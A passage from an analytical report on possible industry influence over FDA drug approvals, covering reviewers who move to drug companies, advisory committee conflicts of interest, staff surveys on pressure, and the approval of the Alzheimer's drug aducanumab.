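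Those talks have covered standards of evidence as well as deadlines. In the agreement for 2018 through 2022, the FDA committed to exploring new trial designs and greater use of "real-world evidence", such as insurance claims and health records. POGO reported fears that this would weaken the standard for approval. It also quoted David Kessler, the FDA commissioner who helped establish the fees, as saying that they had "on balance" made the agency stronger, though he warned of "subtle biases". The new methods could be useful where a conventional trial is impractical, but patients who choose a treatment often differ from those who don't in ways the records may not show.

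Weaker evidence at approval may also affect safety. In the study of antibody drugs, 12 of the 19 that had received accelerated approval later had a safety warning, compared with 22 of the other 64. Hagan and colleagues found no link between the length of the review and later safety warnings. Downing's larger study also found more safety events after accelerated approval. Drugs given accelerated approval treat serious diseases and may carry greater risks whatever evidence the FDA demands, so the comparison does not prove that more trials would have prevented the harm. But a longer review of the same data could not have supplied the evidence from those trials.

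## Staff and advisers who also work for the industry

Many of the people who review drugs at the FDA later work for the companies they used to regulate, and outside experts who advise the agency may take money from those companies. The studies of deadlines and long-term trends treat the FDA as a single body, and few researchers have tested whether these ties affect decisions about drugs. In August, RAPS (2026), a professional society for regulatory specialists, described a review by Forrest and colleagues of 15 empirical studies of influences on the FDA other than clinical evidence. Two-thirds of the studies used the speed of approval as a proxy for the quality of the decision, and none of the review's five categories of influence covered FDA reviewers' careers.

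### How often reviewers move

In 2016 two doctors in Oregon, Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad, published a study that tracked 55 FDA reviewers of blood and cancer drugs from 2001 through 2010. They searched LinkedIn, the research database PubMed and other public sources, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*. Bien and Prasad found that 26 of the reviewers had left the agency and that 15 of those 26 later worked or consulted for drug companies. Another 27 were still at the FDA, according to HealthExec. The pair thought they had undercounted the moves to industry because they could not trace everyone. Mezher (2016), in *FDA and the Public Interest*, quotes them as asking whether regulators "indefatigably act in the public interest". Prasad became head of the FDA's biologics centre in 2025.

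Some reviewers leave to work for companies whose drugs they handled. *FDA's Revolving Door*, a law review article, cites an investigation by the journal *Science* which found that 11 of 16 medical examiners who had left the FDA had gone to companies they used to regulate. One of them, Jeffrey Siegel, had overseen the review of Genentech's arthritis drug Actemra before he joined Genentech.

These counts show how many reviewers might have had a reason to please a company, but not whether any of them acted on it. A cancer specialist who has spent years judging drug trials has few employers outside the industry who would pay for that knowledge. Both the leniency and human-capital hypotheses predict such moves, so choosing between them requires linking each reviewer's career to that reviewer's decisions.

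### A study of 724 reviewers

The fullest attempt to track where FDA reviewers go to work after leaving the agency is Yang's (2023) doctoral dissertation in accounting, *The FDA Revolving Door*. Yang collected the names of 1,738 reviewers from FDA documents for 2009 through 2019 and looked for them on LinkedIn. Yang confidently matched 724 of them and linked these to 1,121 drug applications. By May 2021, 142 of the 724 (19.6%) had joined a drug company that had submitted an application in those years. About 28% had left for other employers, and the rest were still at the FDA.

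The true share of movers is uncertain. If none of the unmatched reviewers had joined such a company, the share would be only 8%. But Yang's definition leaves out consultancies and drug companies that had not yet submitted an application, so it may exclude some people whom Bien and Prasad would have counted.

Yang then compared future leavers with other reviewers who had worked on applications from the same company, using three measures:

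- whether the FDA approved the drug without first refusing it, which could be a sign of leniency;
- how many adverse events people reported to the FDA after approval, since a lax review might let through a worse drug;
- how many days passed between submission and approval, as a sign of effort, because a reviewer who asks more questions makes the review longer.

The comparison adjusted for the year, the type of application, the size of the review team, any earlier refusals, and special routes such as priority review. It also adjusted for how many people had received the drug through Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. Yang classed reviewers as senior if they had a title such as director, team lead or supervisor.

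| Outcome, compared with other reviewers | All future leavers | Junior leavers | Senior leavers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved without a refusal | +0.7 points (−1.5 to 2.9) | −0.5 points (−3.0 to 2.0) | +3.7 points (−0.8 to 8.2) |
| Days from submission to approval | +2.9% (0.9 to 5.0) | +4.9% (2.1 to 7.8) | +1.3% (−0.7 to 3.3) |
| Reports of adverse events | +10% (−1 to 23) | −4% (−14 to 8) | +17% (2 to 35) |

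The percentages and approximate 95% intervals in the table are calculated from Yang's coefficients and standard errors. Junior leavers took about 15 days longer to review a typical application than colleagues at the same level, and the drugs they reviewed had no more adverse events. Senior leavers took about as long as other senior staff, but the drugs they reviewed had more adverse events. Neither group approved significantly more drugs at the first attempt.

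Yang explains the difference by the options open to each group. A junior reviewer who wanted to go easy on a company would have to persuade colleagues and might be found out, so impressing a future employer with thorough work is easier. A supervisor has more say over the outcome and less time for a long review.

If this is right, both hypotheses are partly true, and the people badly affected by the prospect of a job are the ones with the most power over a decision. But only about a quarter of the 142 leavers held a senior post, so the finding about them rests on fewer than 40 people.

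### Distance as a sign of a tempting employer

Yang could not test whether reviewers were lenient towards the company that later hired them, because only 32 of the 7,352 pairings of reviewer and application involved the reviewer's later employer. That is hard to reconcile with the *Science* investigation, in which most of the staff who left had joined companies they had regulated. The small group in *Science* may have been unusual, or Yang's LinkedIn sample may have missed people who made this kind of move. Yang also suggests that conflict-of-interest rules may have discouraged such moves.

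Yang used distance to estimate which companies a reviewer would have wanted to work for. Surveys suggest that location matters greatly to people choosing a job, so a reviewer who went to a company in New Jersey had probably been interested in other employers nearby. For each reviewer who left for industry, Yang measured how far each applicant company was from the reviewer's first industry employer, then compared the reviewer's work on near and distant companies. This avoids comparing different reviewers, who might have had harder or easier work.

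When the company was half as far away, its drug had about 8% more adverse event reports and the review took nearly 2% longer. Yang repeated the test using the company's distance from the reviewer's first American college, which nothing during a review could affect. Halving that distance was associated with about 12% more adverse events for leavers than for other reviewers. Among the other reviewers, distance from college made no clear difference, so fondness for a home region does not seem to explain the result.

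One of Yang's checks casts some doubt on the college result. Yang sorted the distances into five groups and reran the tests to make sure that a few extreme distances were not responsible for the results. The estimate for employers kept its sign, but the estimate for colleges changed sign. Yang describes both as consistent with the main results. The college groups may be in the opposite order, but the dissertation does not explain the change.

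### Problems with the measures

The Medicare figures only partly adjust for how many people take a drug, because they cover few patients under 65 and Medicare's prescription plans do not normally pay for drugs given in hospital. A senior reviewer who handled drugs for common diseases in younger adults could therefore wrongly look lenient.

Yang's adjustments also leave out the disease each drug treats. FDA reviewers work in divisions organised by disease, and Downing's study found almost four times the rate of safety events among psychiatric drugs. If one division both handled riskier drugs and lost more of its supervisors to industry, its supervisors would seem to have approved worse drugs. The distance tests mostly avoid this problem because they compare each reviewer with himself or herself, but differences between companies can distort them more. In those tests, drugs from companies that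 had ever hired an FDA reviewer had about 2.7 times as many reports as other companies' drugs. A small error in adjusting for such a large difference could make distance appear to have an effect.

The number of days a review takes is a weak measure of one person's effort. Six or seven of Yang's reviewers worked on the average application, and all of them are assigned the same total. The total also includes the time a company spends preparing its answer to a refusal. For nearby companies, longer reviews went together with more adverse events, which Yang interprets as extra effort combined with leniency. A simpler explanation is that these applications were more difficult, since a difficult drug could take longer to review and cause more harm afterwards. That would still leave unexplained why future leavers had more difficult applications from nearby companies than other reviewers did, but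 the possibility remains open.

The data include only the 1,121 applications that were eventually approved, because the FDA does not publish the others. If an employee who later left the agency had pushed to reject a bad drug, and the FDA never approved it, that review would be missing from the data. Yang asked the FDA for unapproved applications and for records of meetings with companies, but it refused both requests.

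### What companies gain from hiring reviewers

Yang also found that when a company employed people with more experience reviewing for the FDA, its next drugs were more likely to win approval without a refusal and had fewer adverse events. This supports the idea that former reviewers bring useful knowledge.

However, the estimates seem too large to be the effect of hiring alone. They imply that a company that went from no former reviewers to one with two years' experience would have about 42% fewer reports of adverse events and a first-attempt approval rate about nine percentage points higher. Yang counted former reviewers who worked for the company in the year it submitted its application, by which time it had chosen the drug and finished most of the trials. A new employee could still improve the label or the plan for managing risks, but could hardly make the drug itself much safer. Some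 of the difference may arise because companies hire former reviewers when they are also becoming better organised in other ways.

In Yang's data, only senior reviewers' experience was clearly linked to approval, and only junior reviewers' experience was linked, weakly, to fewer adverse events. But the differences between the two groups were well within the range of chance, so the data do not support Yang's claim that senior reviewers help companies get approval while junior ones help them make better drugs.

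Yang presented the work at an accounting conference in January 2023, where the programme listed it as *FDA Revolving Door*. It does not seem to have appeared in a journal since. Four academics supervised it, but it has not had outside criticism like the FDA economists' criticism of Carpenter's results, which led to corrections. It is best treated as a first estimate of an effect that nobody else has measured at the FDA.

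### The better evidence from patents

A study of the US Patent and Trademark Office avoids several of these problems. In the working paper *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018, revised 2024), Tabakovic and Wollmann analysed just over a million patent applications. Patent examiners decide how much legal protection an invention deserves. Many leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications for inventors.

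The patent office sends each application to a small group of examiners who specialise in its technology, then assigns it to one of them more or less at random. Examiners therefore can't choose easy applications from a firm they would like to join. Since each examiner sees applications from many firms, Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how the same examiner treated different firms, and how different examiners treated the same firm.

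Patent examiners' grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for the firm that later hired them than for other firms, compared with an average grant rate of 63%. They also favored other firms located near their future employer. In the model with the most adjustments, the grant rate was 5.0 points higher for firms in the same postal district as that employer and 2.3 points higher for firms elsewhere in the same city.

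Some of this could have happened without any hope of a job, if an examiner admired a firm's work, approved more of it, and then went to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested such explanations in several ways. The effect was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners, such as 2005, and smaller in years like 2009, when they hired a third as many. Examiners who later left also favoured firms near their old college, while those who stayed did not. Other patents later cited the favoured firms' patents 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that the examiners had accepted weaker inventions.

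This study gave Yang the idea of using distance, and the two sets of results point in the same direction. But conditions at the FDA differ in ways that should reduce the effect. Junior patent examiners have great freedom because their busy supervisors approve most of their work with little checking. At the FDA, several specialists write separate evaluations and a senior official signs the decision. A dangerous drug can also damage the reputations of everyone who approved it, whereas a poor patent rarely causes a public scandal. However, FDA supervisors have the kind of discretion that junior patent examiners have, and they are the group in which Yang found signs of leniency.

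Results from other agencies also vary. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) contrasts the findings on patents with those on other parts of government and concludes that the value of such moves depends on the agency. As Tabakovic and Wollmann point out, earlier studies of bank examiners tended not to find capture, and law firms that defend companies against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, hire its harsher lawyers. One study of credit-rating analysts who later joined investment banks found that they were more accurate than their colleagues overall, except when they rated the bank that later hired them. Those analysts seem to have been expert in most cases and lenient in the few that mattered for their next job. Yang interprets the FDA results differently, arguing that staff who later left favored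 the more attractive employers, the junior ones through extra effort and the senior ones through leniency.

### Advisers who vote on drugs

The outside experts on the FDA's advisory committees often work at universities and may consult for drug companies or run trials for them. Unlike FDA reviewers, they can have these ties while advising the agency. The FDA checks for conflicts of interest before each meeting and sometimes lets an expert take part despite having one.

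Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, studied 15 years of votes by 1,379 committee members. The data included almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2016). Members with financial ties only to the drug's sponsor were more likely to vote in its favour, but those with ties to several companies showed no such bias.

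Experts who work for several competing companies may be less biased than those who work for only one, because they depend less on each company and may have reason to protect a reputation for independent judgement. A simple count of payments would make them look more compromised. As Pham-Kanter told Relias Media, "Not all ties are alike." If this is right, a rule that excluded everyone with industry money would remove more unbiased experts than biased ones. The study still can't show that the money changed anyone's mind, since a company may choose consultants who already think well of its drugs.

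*Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, by contrast, reports a consistent but weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's own narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' level of expertise and other characteristics explained their votes better than money did. The broader definition would tend to include more experts with several clients, so the result it produced may not contradict Pham-Kanter's.

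Biased votes also don't necessarily change a committee's advice. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, describes research that found conflicts of interest had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. If two members of a twelve-person committee switched from no to yes, a 5–7 defeat would become a 7–5 majority, but a 4–8 defeat would become only a tie. Either way, the FDA could ignore the vote.

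Companies may also pay advisers after the vote, and a check before the meeting will miss those payments. A 2018 investigation in *Science*, summarised in Gizmodo's *Doctors Who Recommend Drugs for Approval Often Get Big Pharma Money After*, found that many advisers who had no clear conflict when they served later received income or research funding from companies whose drugs they had supported. It reported that 40 of 107 doctors had received more than $10,000 from those companies or their competitors.

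Drug companies routinely pay leading specialists, and the FDA chooses its advisers from the same group, so the figures do not show that companies were rewarding favourable votes. A better test would compare a company's later payments to advisers who voted for its drug with its payments to those who voted against it. If the company paid both groups about equally, it was probably buying expertise.

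A committee's lay members can also have indirect financial ties to industry. Each committee may include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who often belong to advocacy groups. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined how many of those groups had industry funding. They note that the FDA has paid less attention to these ties than to those of its scientific advisers.

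### Curtis Wright and OxyContin

Critics of the revolving door most often cite Curtis Wright, the FDA medical officer who led the medical review of OxyContin, an opioid painkiller made by Purdue Pharma. The FDA approved it in December 1995. OxyContin's first label said that the tablet's delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability", although no trial had tested this. Purdue's sales staff used the sentence to reassure doctors, and the FDA removed it in 2001, when abuse of the drug was already widespread. Wright left the agency in 1997, worked briefly for another company, and joined Purdue in 1998.

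The case shows that a reviewer could approve a drug with a seriously misleading label and work for its maker within three years. There is no public evidence that Purdue had offered him a job at the time of the review, and the case does not prove that the hope of one affected it.

According to a confidential memo by federal prosecutors, which the journalist Patrick Radden Keefe describes in *Empire of Pain* (2021), Purdue staff rented a room near Wright's office and spent several days there helping him with his review. This is more troubling than Wright's work in industry, because it would have compromised the FDA's independence even if he had never worked there.

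People also remember Wright because OxyContin did so much harm. A reviewer who approves a safe drug and then joins its maker attracts little notice, so well-known cases don't show how often such moves follow bad decisions.

### Rules for people who leave

Federal law lets an FDA reviewer join a drug company, even one whose product the reviewer has just approved. It mainly limits the reviewer's contact with the government afterwards.

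| Who | What the law forbids | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Staff discussing a job with a company | Working on official matters that affect that company's finances | While the talks last |
| Anyone who worked personally and substantially on an application | Representing the company to the government on that application | Permanently |
| Anyone who was officially responsible for an application in their last year | The same | Two years |
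| Senior officials | Contacting their old agency for someone else to seek official action | One year |

A former reviewer may still privately advise a new employer on how to deal with the FDA. In July 2024, Peter Doshi reported in the *BMJ* article *Revolving door* on emails he had obtained, in which the agency's ethics staff told departing employees that the rules did not prevent work "behind the scenes". The employees included people who had worked on vaccines and were leaving for Moderna, a vaccine maker. The advice described the law accurately, so preventing such work would require Congress to change the statute.

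These rules deal mainly with influence after someone moves to industry, while studies by Yang and by Tabakovic and Wollmann found signs of leniency before the move. A reviewer must step aside once job talks begin, but may have hoped for a job for years before that. In both studies, the apparent leniency also extended to companies that never hired the official, so banning reviewers from joining companies whose drugs they had reviewed would leave much of the incentive in place.

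A longer waiting period before any industry job would weaken the incentive more, but Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that their results do not by themselves justify such limits, which could deter talented people from government work and reduce the effort of those who take it. Texas McCombs' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes a 2026 study of SEC officials who had come from industry. The researchers argue that professional loyalties may outlast the usual waiting period of one or two years, although these loyalties weaken as officials spend more time in government.

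In January 2025 President Trump revoked a Biden order under which political appointees had agreed to stricter limits than the law requires. This did not affect most FDA reviewers, who are career staff. That April the FDA said it would limit the role of drug company employees on its advisory committees wherever the law allowed. The change may have improved the committees' public standing, but industry representatives on drug committees had no vote, so it did not address the conflicts among voting members that Pham-Kanter studied.

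In 2025, the FDA's two most senior officials for medicines moved to large drug companies. Patrizia Cavazzoni, who had run the drug centre, left in January and became chief medical officer of Pfizer the following month. Peter Marks, who had run the biologics centre, joined Eli Lilly in the autumn after the administration forced him out in March. A job in industry also offers security to officials who fear the same treatment. That year's staff cuts may therefore have given the remaining reviewers more reason to think about future employers, whether by impressing them with careful work or by avoiding offence.

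## What reviewers report, and the approval of aducanumab

Researchers who study careers infer what reviewers wanted from where they later worked. Several surveys have instead collected FDA staff's own accounts. Many drug reviewers said they had too little time to review drugs, and a minority said they had been pressed to approve one. The surveys reveal little about how the agency and a sponsor work together on a particular drug, but investigators have documented this in detail for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 after the agency's outside advisers had declined to support it.

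### The inspector general's survey

The most relevant survey is in *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), an audit by the Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department. The head of the FDA's drug centre had requested the audit. In late 2002 the auditors invited everyone who reviewed drugs at the centre, from junior scientists to division directors, to complete an anonymous web questionnaire. Of an estimated 846 eligible people, 401 (47%) answered.

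| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| Six months is not enough for a priority review | 58% |
| Ten months is not enough for a standard review | 25% |
| The process had become worse at allowing in-depth, science-based reviews (staff of five years or more) | 40% |
| The workplace allowed differing scientific opinions to a small extent or not at all | 21% |
| They had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend approval, despite reservations about its safety, efficacy or quality | 18% |
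| They were confident in the FDA's decisions on efficacy | 78% |
| They were confident in the FDA's decisions on safety | 64% |

The auditors' other work supports the complaints about time. They examined the files of all 15 new molecular entities that the drug centre approved in fiscal year 2001, and found that companies had submitted 27% of their label amendments in the last 14 days of the review. This fits Carpenter's suggestion that a deadline may cause harm through its effect on the label. Advisory committee meetings on new drug applications also fell from 40 in 1998 to 23 in 2001. Companies were filing fewer applications by then, but managers said the review goals discouraged them from holding meetings.

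In interviews, however, reviewers said they did not believe they were ignoring important data to meet the goals. The inspector general reported no evidence of a danger to public health, but had not looked for any.

The 18% figure appears in the body of the audit but not in its executive summary, which stressed reviewers' confidence. Two advocacy groups, the Union of Concerned Scientists and Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), later obtained the full results under the Freedom of Information Act. PEER's *FDA Scientists Issued Early Warnings on Drug Approvals* emphasised that 36% of respondents were only somewhat or not at all confident that final decisions adequately assessed a drug's safety. The 64% in the table are the remaining respondents, so the two accounts describe the same answers.

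### Later surveys of FDA scientists

The two groups ran their own survey in 2006, and the Union of Concerned Scientists repeated it in various forms until 2018. All these surveys covered scientists across the FDA, including those who work on food and medical devices.

| Survey | Sent to | Answered | A result on pressure or influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 5,918 | 997 (17%) | 15% had been asked, for non-scientific reasons, to alter or leave out information or conclusions |
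| 2011 | 7,043 | 997 (14%) | 40% thought business influence on final decisions "too high" |
| 2015 | 11,301 | 1,866 (16.5%) | 33% thought the consideration given to business interests "about right" |
| 2018 | 9,378 | 354 (3.8%) | 36% thought business influence hindered science-based decisions |

The results in the last column do not form a trend, because the questions differ. The number of surveys sent out in 2006 comes from the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Survey: FDA Scientists* (2008).

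The questionnaire and full results are in the Union of Concerned Scientists and PEER's *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* (2006). In the survey, 145 people said that someone had asked them to alter documents, though 76 of them chose "seldom". The 145 are 15% of everyone who answered the question, or 18.4% without those who ticked "not applicable". Lab Online's *Survey finds FDA scientists pressured to exclude and alter findings* (2006) gave the higher figure, and the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Scientists Report Their Safety Concerns in Poll* gave the lower one.

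The Los Angeles Times also wrote that more than a third of respondents thought officials cared more about speeding products to market than about their safety. The survey asked whether FDA leaders were "as committed to product safety" as to bringing products to market. About 37% disagreed and 48% agreed. Most of the 37% probably meant what the newspaper wrote, but its wording is stronger than the statement they rejected.

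Some 47% of respondents knew of at least a few cases in which commercial interests had "inappropriately induced or attempted to induce" a change in an FDA decision. For advocacy groups, the figure was 38%. On a similar question, 38% also knew of cases in which members of Congress had inappropriately involved themselves in FDA decisions. Scientists thus reported improper influence from industry more often than from the other two, but not by a wide margin. The figures for industry and advocacy groups include failed attempts, and several respondents may have had the same case in mind.

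Respondents' opinions of the FDA's leaders had improved by 2011. The number who agreed that leaders were as committed to safety as to market access rose from 476 to 694, with the same total number of respondents. RAPS put the 2011 figure at 76.2%. But in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Voices of Scientists at the FDA* (2012), 238 scientists said they had frequently or occasionally experienced corporate interests forcing the FDA to withdraw or significantly modify a protective policy or action, and 253 said the same of members of Congress.

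In *Progress and Problems* (2015), the Union of Concerned Scientists compared the FDA with three other science agencies. FDA staff were the most likely of the four groups to consider the weight given to business interests about right. The results in the union's fact sheet (2018) were also mixed. About two-thirds of respondents agreed that the FDA followed its scientific integrity policy. One scientist wrote that nobody was falsifying data, but that "the strong emphasis on approving drugs leads to pressure to downplay safety information."

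The 2006 questionnaire had no question about whether review deadlines were long enough. The closest one, which later surveys repeated, was whether respondents had enough time and resources to keep up with advances in their profession. According to the trade publication In Vivo, 36% said they did in 2006, 58% in the next survey, 47% in 2015 and 50% in 2018.

### Who answers, and what a report of pressure means

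Most of the people who received these questionnaires did not return them. In the inspector general's survey, the 18% who reported pressure were about 72 of 401 respondents. The true share among eligible reviewers could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the nonrespondents had felt pressure, to 61%, if all of them had. Nonresponse was far worse in the 2018 survey, in which the 36% who complained of business influence were 114 of the more than 9,000 people who received it.

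People with a grievance may be more likely to respond, which would exaggerate the problem, but fear could have the opposite effect. The drug centre hosted the inspector general's questionnaire on its own internal network, and the auditors acknowledged that some staff might not have responded because they doubted it was anonymous. In Pharmaceutical Executive, the Union of Concerned Scientists denied that its 2006 respondents were malcontents, saying three-quarters had been at the FDA for more than six years. Its own results put the share with at least six years' service at two-thirds, and long service does not show that respondents were typical.

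The drug centre's own survey from 2000, which the inspector general also reported, provides better evidence. The centre wrote to a random sample of 188 reviewers, and 72% replied. A third of them did not feel comfortable expressing a differing opinion. Since this survey also found reluctance to disagree, with a much higher response rate, the reluctance is unlikely to be explained entirely by disgruntled reviewers being more likely to reply.

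Answers to the inspector general's question do not show who applied the pressure, whether the FDA approved the drug, or whether the reviewer's doubts were justified. A reviewer may experience a supervisor's reasonable disagreement as pressure, and if reviewers tend to be too cautious, some of that pressure could benefit patients. Interpreting the 18% as a bias towards industry would also require knowing how many reviewers had felt pressure to refuse a drug.

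The answer also doesn't show how any influence reached reviewers. The auditors linked reviewers' silence to the fear of slowing down a review, which suggests pressure from deadlines. After an earlier survey of FDA medical officers, Public Citizen recommended protecting them from Congress and the agency's senior staff as well as from industry.

The surveys suggest that official files understate disagreement. The auditors found only one documented dispute in the 15 approvals they examined, although a fifth of survey respondents thought the workplace gave little or no room for dissent. The most recent of these surveys dates from early 2018, so none covers the staff cuts of 2025.

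### More meetings with sponsors

When Congress renewed the fees in 1997, it required the FDA to meet sponsors on request. In fiscal year 2001 the drug centre granted 94% of requests and held 1,021 formal meetings, mostly before the company had submitted its application. Later fee agreements added more types of meeting, with their own time goals. According to FDA figures, one typical meeting, held at the end of phase 2 trials, took between 124 and 543 hours of staff time. Even at 124 hours each, the 1,021 meetings would have occupied about 60 people full time for a year.

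In the inspector general's surveys, 94% of FDA respondents and 96% of sponsors said that contact between them during drug development made the review more effective. The auditors sat in on nine meetings with sponsors and saw the FDA ask for more rigour. At one, FDA staff urged a company to run toxicity tests on everyone in its trial, not just the sample it had planned to test.

The same staff later judge the trials they advised on. The auditors thought the two roles did not necessarily conflict but needed careful boundaries. A reviewer who helped design a trial may find it harder to call it inadequate, and a company that followed the FDA's advice will expect the agency to stand by that advice.

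The drug centre refused to accept 17% of applications for review in 1993 but only 4% in 2000, and it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from helping companies and how much from leniency. The auditors credited part of it to better applications, which the FDA's advice had helped companies prepare. Reviewers, one of whom called the agency a "victim of its own kindness", told the auditors that it was also accepting some applications it should have turned away.

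### How the FDA came to approve aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, began two large phase 3 trials in 2015. In March 2019 it stopped both after an independent committee's futility analysis indicated that they were unlikely to succeed. Later data suggested that a high dose had slowed patients' decline in one trial, but the other still showed no benefit.

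The fullest account of what followed is *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by staff of the US House committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce. (Aduhelm was the drug's brand name.) In May 2019 Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the data with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office, at a conference in Philadelphia. Dunn suggested a formal meeting, which took place on 14 June. The two sides agreed there to analyse the data further, and the FDA wrote in its minutes that this should be a "bilateral effort" through a joint working group.

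Over the next year, FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges, including more than 40 meetings of the working group. Biogen completed its application on 7 July 2020.

The FDA put the application to an advisory committee on 6 November 2020. Normally the agency and the sponsor each write a briefing document for the committee, but this time they wrote one together. The FDA had previously done this only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement, whereas its own statisticians had doubts about aducanumab's inconsistent results. None of the 11 committee members supported approval, and they did not accept the one successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked.

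On 7 April 2021 an internal council of senior FDA experts also responded unfavourably to the case for ordinary approval. The agency then turned to accelerated approval, which lets it rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It told Biogen of the change on 28 April and approved the drug on 7 June because aducanumab reduced amyloid plaque. The agency had never asked the advisory committee about accelerated approval.

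Three members of the committee resigned in protest at the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, called it "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history". The FDA gave Biogen until August 2029 to complete a trial to confirm that the drug helped patients.

Few patients ever took aducanumab. Biogen priced it at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. Several large hospitals refused to use the drug, and it earned only $3 million in 2021. In April 2022 Medicare limited coverage to people in approved studies, and Biogen soon dismantled most of its sales operation for the drug. In January 2024 the company announced it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial. It said it was moving resources to other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision was unrelated to the drug's safety or efficacy.

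### What Congress found and how the FDA replied

The committees' staff spent 18 months on the investigation and reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents. House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Maloney and Pallone Release Staff Report on Review, Approval, and Pricing* (2022) announced the results on 29 December on behalf of the committees' two Democratic chairs. The staff objected to four aspects of the FDA's conduct:

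- The FDA did not know how often its staff had been in contact with Biogen, because it had no clear record of informal meetings. The investigators found 66 calls and email exchanges that nobody had formally recorded.
- The joint briefing document did not adequately represent the disagreement inside the FDA. It also gave Biogen early sight of the agency's views. In October 2020 FDA staff asked the company to move a paragraph that the agency had drafted into Biogen's own section.
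- The FDA considered ordinary approval for nine months but took only three weeks to switch to accelerated approval.
- The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people at an early stage. The FDA narrowed it a month after approval.

The FDA had already investigated part of this after Public Citizen complained in December 2020 and January 2021. Its internal review, finished eight days before the approval, found no evidence that the contacts before Biogen applied were "anything but appropriate in this situation". The reviewers noted that the agency often put extra effort into diseases without good treatments. But they found that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects", that managers had dealt with the scientific dispute too late, and that the agency should not have used a joint document while its offices disagreed.

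After the congressional report, the FDA defended both the contacts and the decision. It told Fortune (2022) that "it is the agency's job to frequently interact with companies" so that it has adequate information for its decisions. In a statement reported by Good Morning America, it said it had based the approval on its scientific evaluation of the data and had begun making changes in line with the committees' recommendations.

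Those changes were mostly procedural. A plan from July 2021 proposed guidelines for joint briefing documents, training in how to record contacts with sponsors, and a workshop for managers on handling scientific disagreement. The FDA was still carrying out its internal reviewers' recommendations in August 2022.

Congress made a larger change in a law signed on the day the committees published their findings. It allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before the agency grants accelerated approval. The report came too late to prompt the law, but the controversy over aducanumab had helped build support for it.

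### Which explanation fits the case

The case best supports the information channel. For a year, officials in the neuroscience office analysed the data alongside employees of a company that stood to earn, by its own estimate, up to $18 billion a year. The officials came to see the results more favourably than the FDA's statisticians, the advisory committee or the expert council did. However, Dunn's office may have been open to the drug before the working group existed. If so, the officials' views partly led to the close collaboration, rather than resulting from it.

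The fee agreements made some of this contact routine. The June 2019 session was a "Type C" meeting, one of the standard types the agreements define. But the FDA chose to go beyond its commitments with a joint working group and more than 40 meetings, which no fee agreement required and most sponsors do not get.

The timing also fits the theory of deadlines. The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021, its goal date after a three-month extension. It agreed on a new legal basis for approval in the last weeks and had to correct the label within a month of approving the drug, which looks like the late rush that Carpenter described. But the FDA could also have met the deadline by refusing the drug, so the deadline cannot explain why the agency approved it.

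Money explains less, since nothing in the episode ties the decision to the next round of fee talks.

Patients' needs are a strong rival explanation for the approval. More than six million Americans had Alzheimer's disease, and no drug on the market slowed it. An agency that wanted to protect its reputation with patients could have approved a doubtful drug even if taxes had paid all its reviewers. Some officials may also have believed that removing amyloid would help. In September 2022 Biogen and its partner Eisai reported that lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, had slowed patients' decline in a trial of 1,795 people. That result made the belief more plausible, but the FDA did not have it in 2021, and it concerned a different drug.

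The broad label is difficult to attribute to Biogen or the FDA alone. Biogen had applied for one, and the FDA recommended it, even though Biogen's own Alzheimer's team worried that claiming so much would damage the company's credibility. At that point, the FDA was at least as willing as Biogen to go beyond the evidence.

In *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*, the Canadian legal scholar Herder (2023) argues that the fee goals also lead staff to prioritise the next application over studies of drugs already approved. He draws on interviews with 23 senior FDA officials, one of whom said that a promising new therapy was likely to get higher priority than the plan for a follow-up study. His example is gemtuzumab, a leukaemia drug that won accelerated approval in 2000. Its confirmatory trial did not begin until 2004 and showed no benefit, and the drug stayed on sale until 2010. Herder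 proposes stopping the review clock for accelerated approvals until the FDA and the sponsor have agreed on the design of the follow-up study.

Herder also warns against building reforms around a single notorious drug. As with OxyContin, a case known for its bad outcome is a poor guide to how often close contact between regulators and companies leads to bad outcomes. In other well-known cases, the FDA acted against a company's wishes. In 2011 it withdrew its approval of bevacizumab for breast cancer despite fierce opposition from patients and the manufacturer, Genentech, in a dispute that one official remembered as "Armageddon".

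The approval of aducanumab shows that the FDA's safeguards can fail together. The agency's statisticians, advisory committee and expert council all raised objections, and the drug still reached the market by another route. To find out whether close contact makes such outcomes more likely, researchers would have to compare many drugs by how much contact each sponsor had with the agency. The FDA's records would not have allowed this comparison, because they were incomplete even for aducanumab.

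## Who pays the examiner: a field experiment and other countries' regulators

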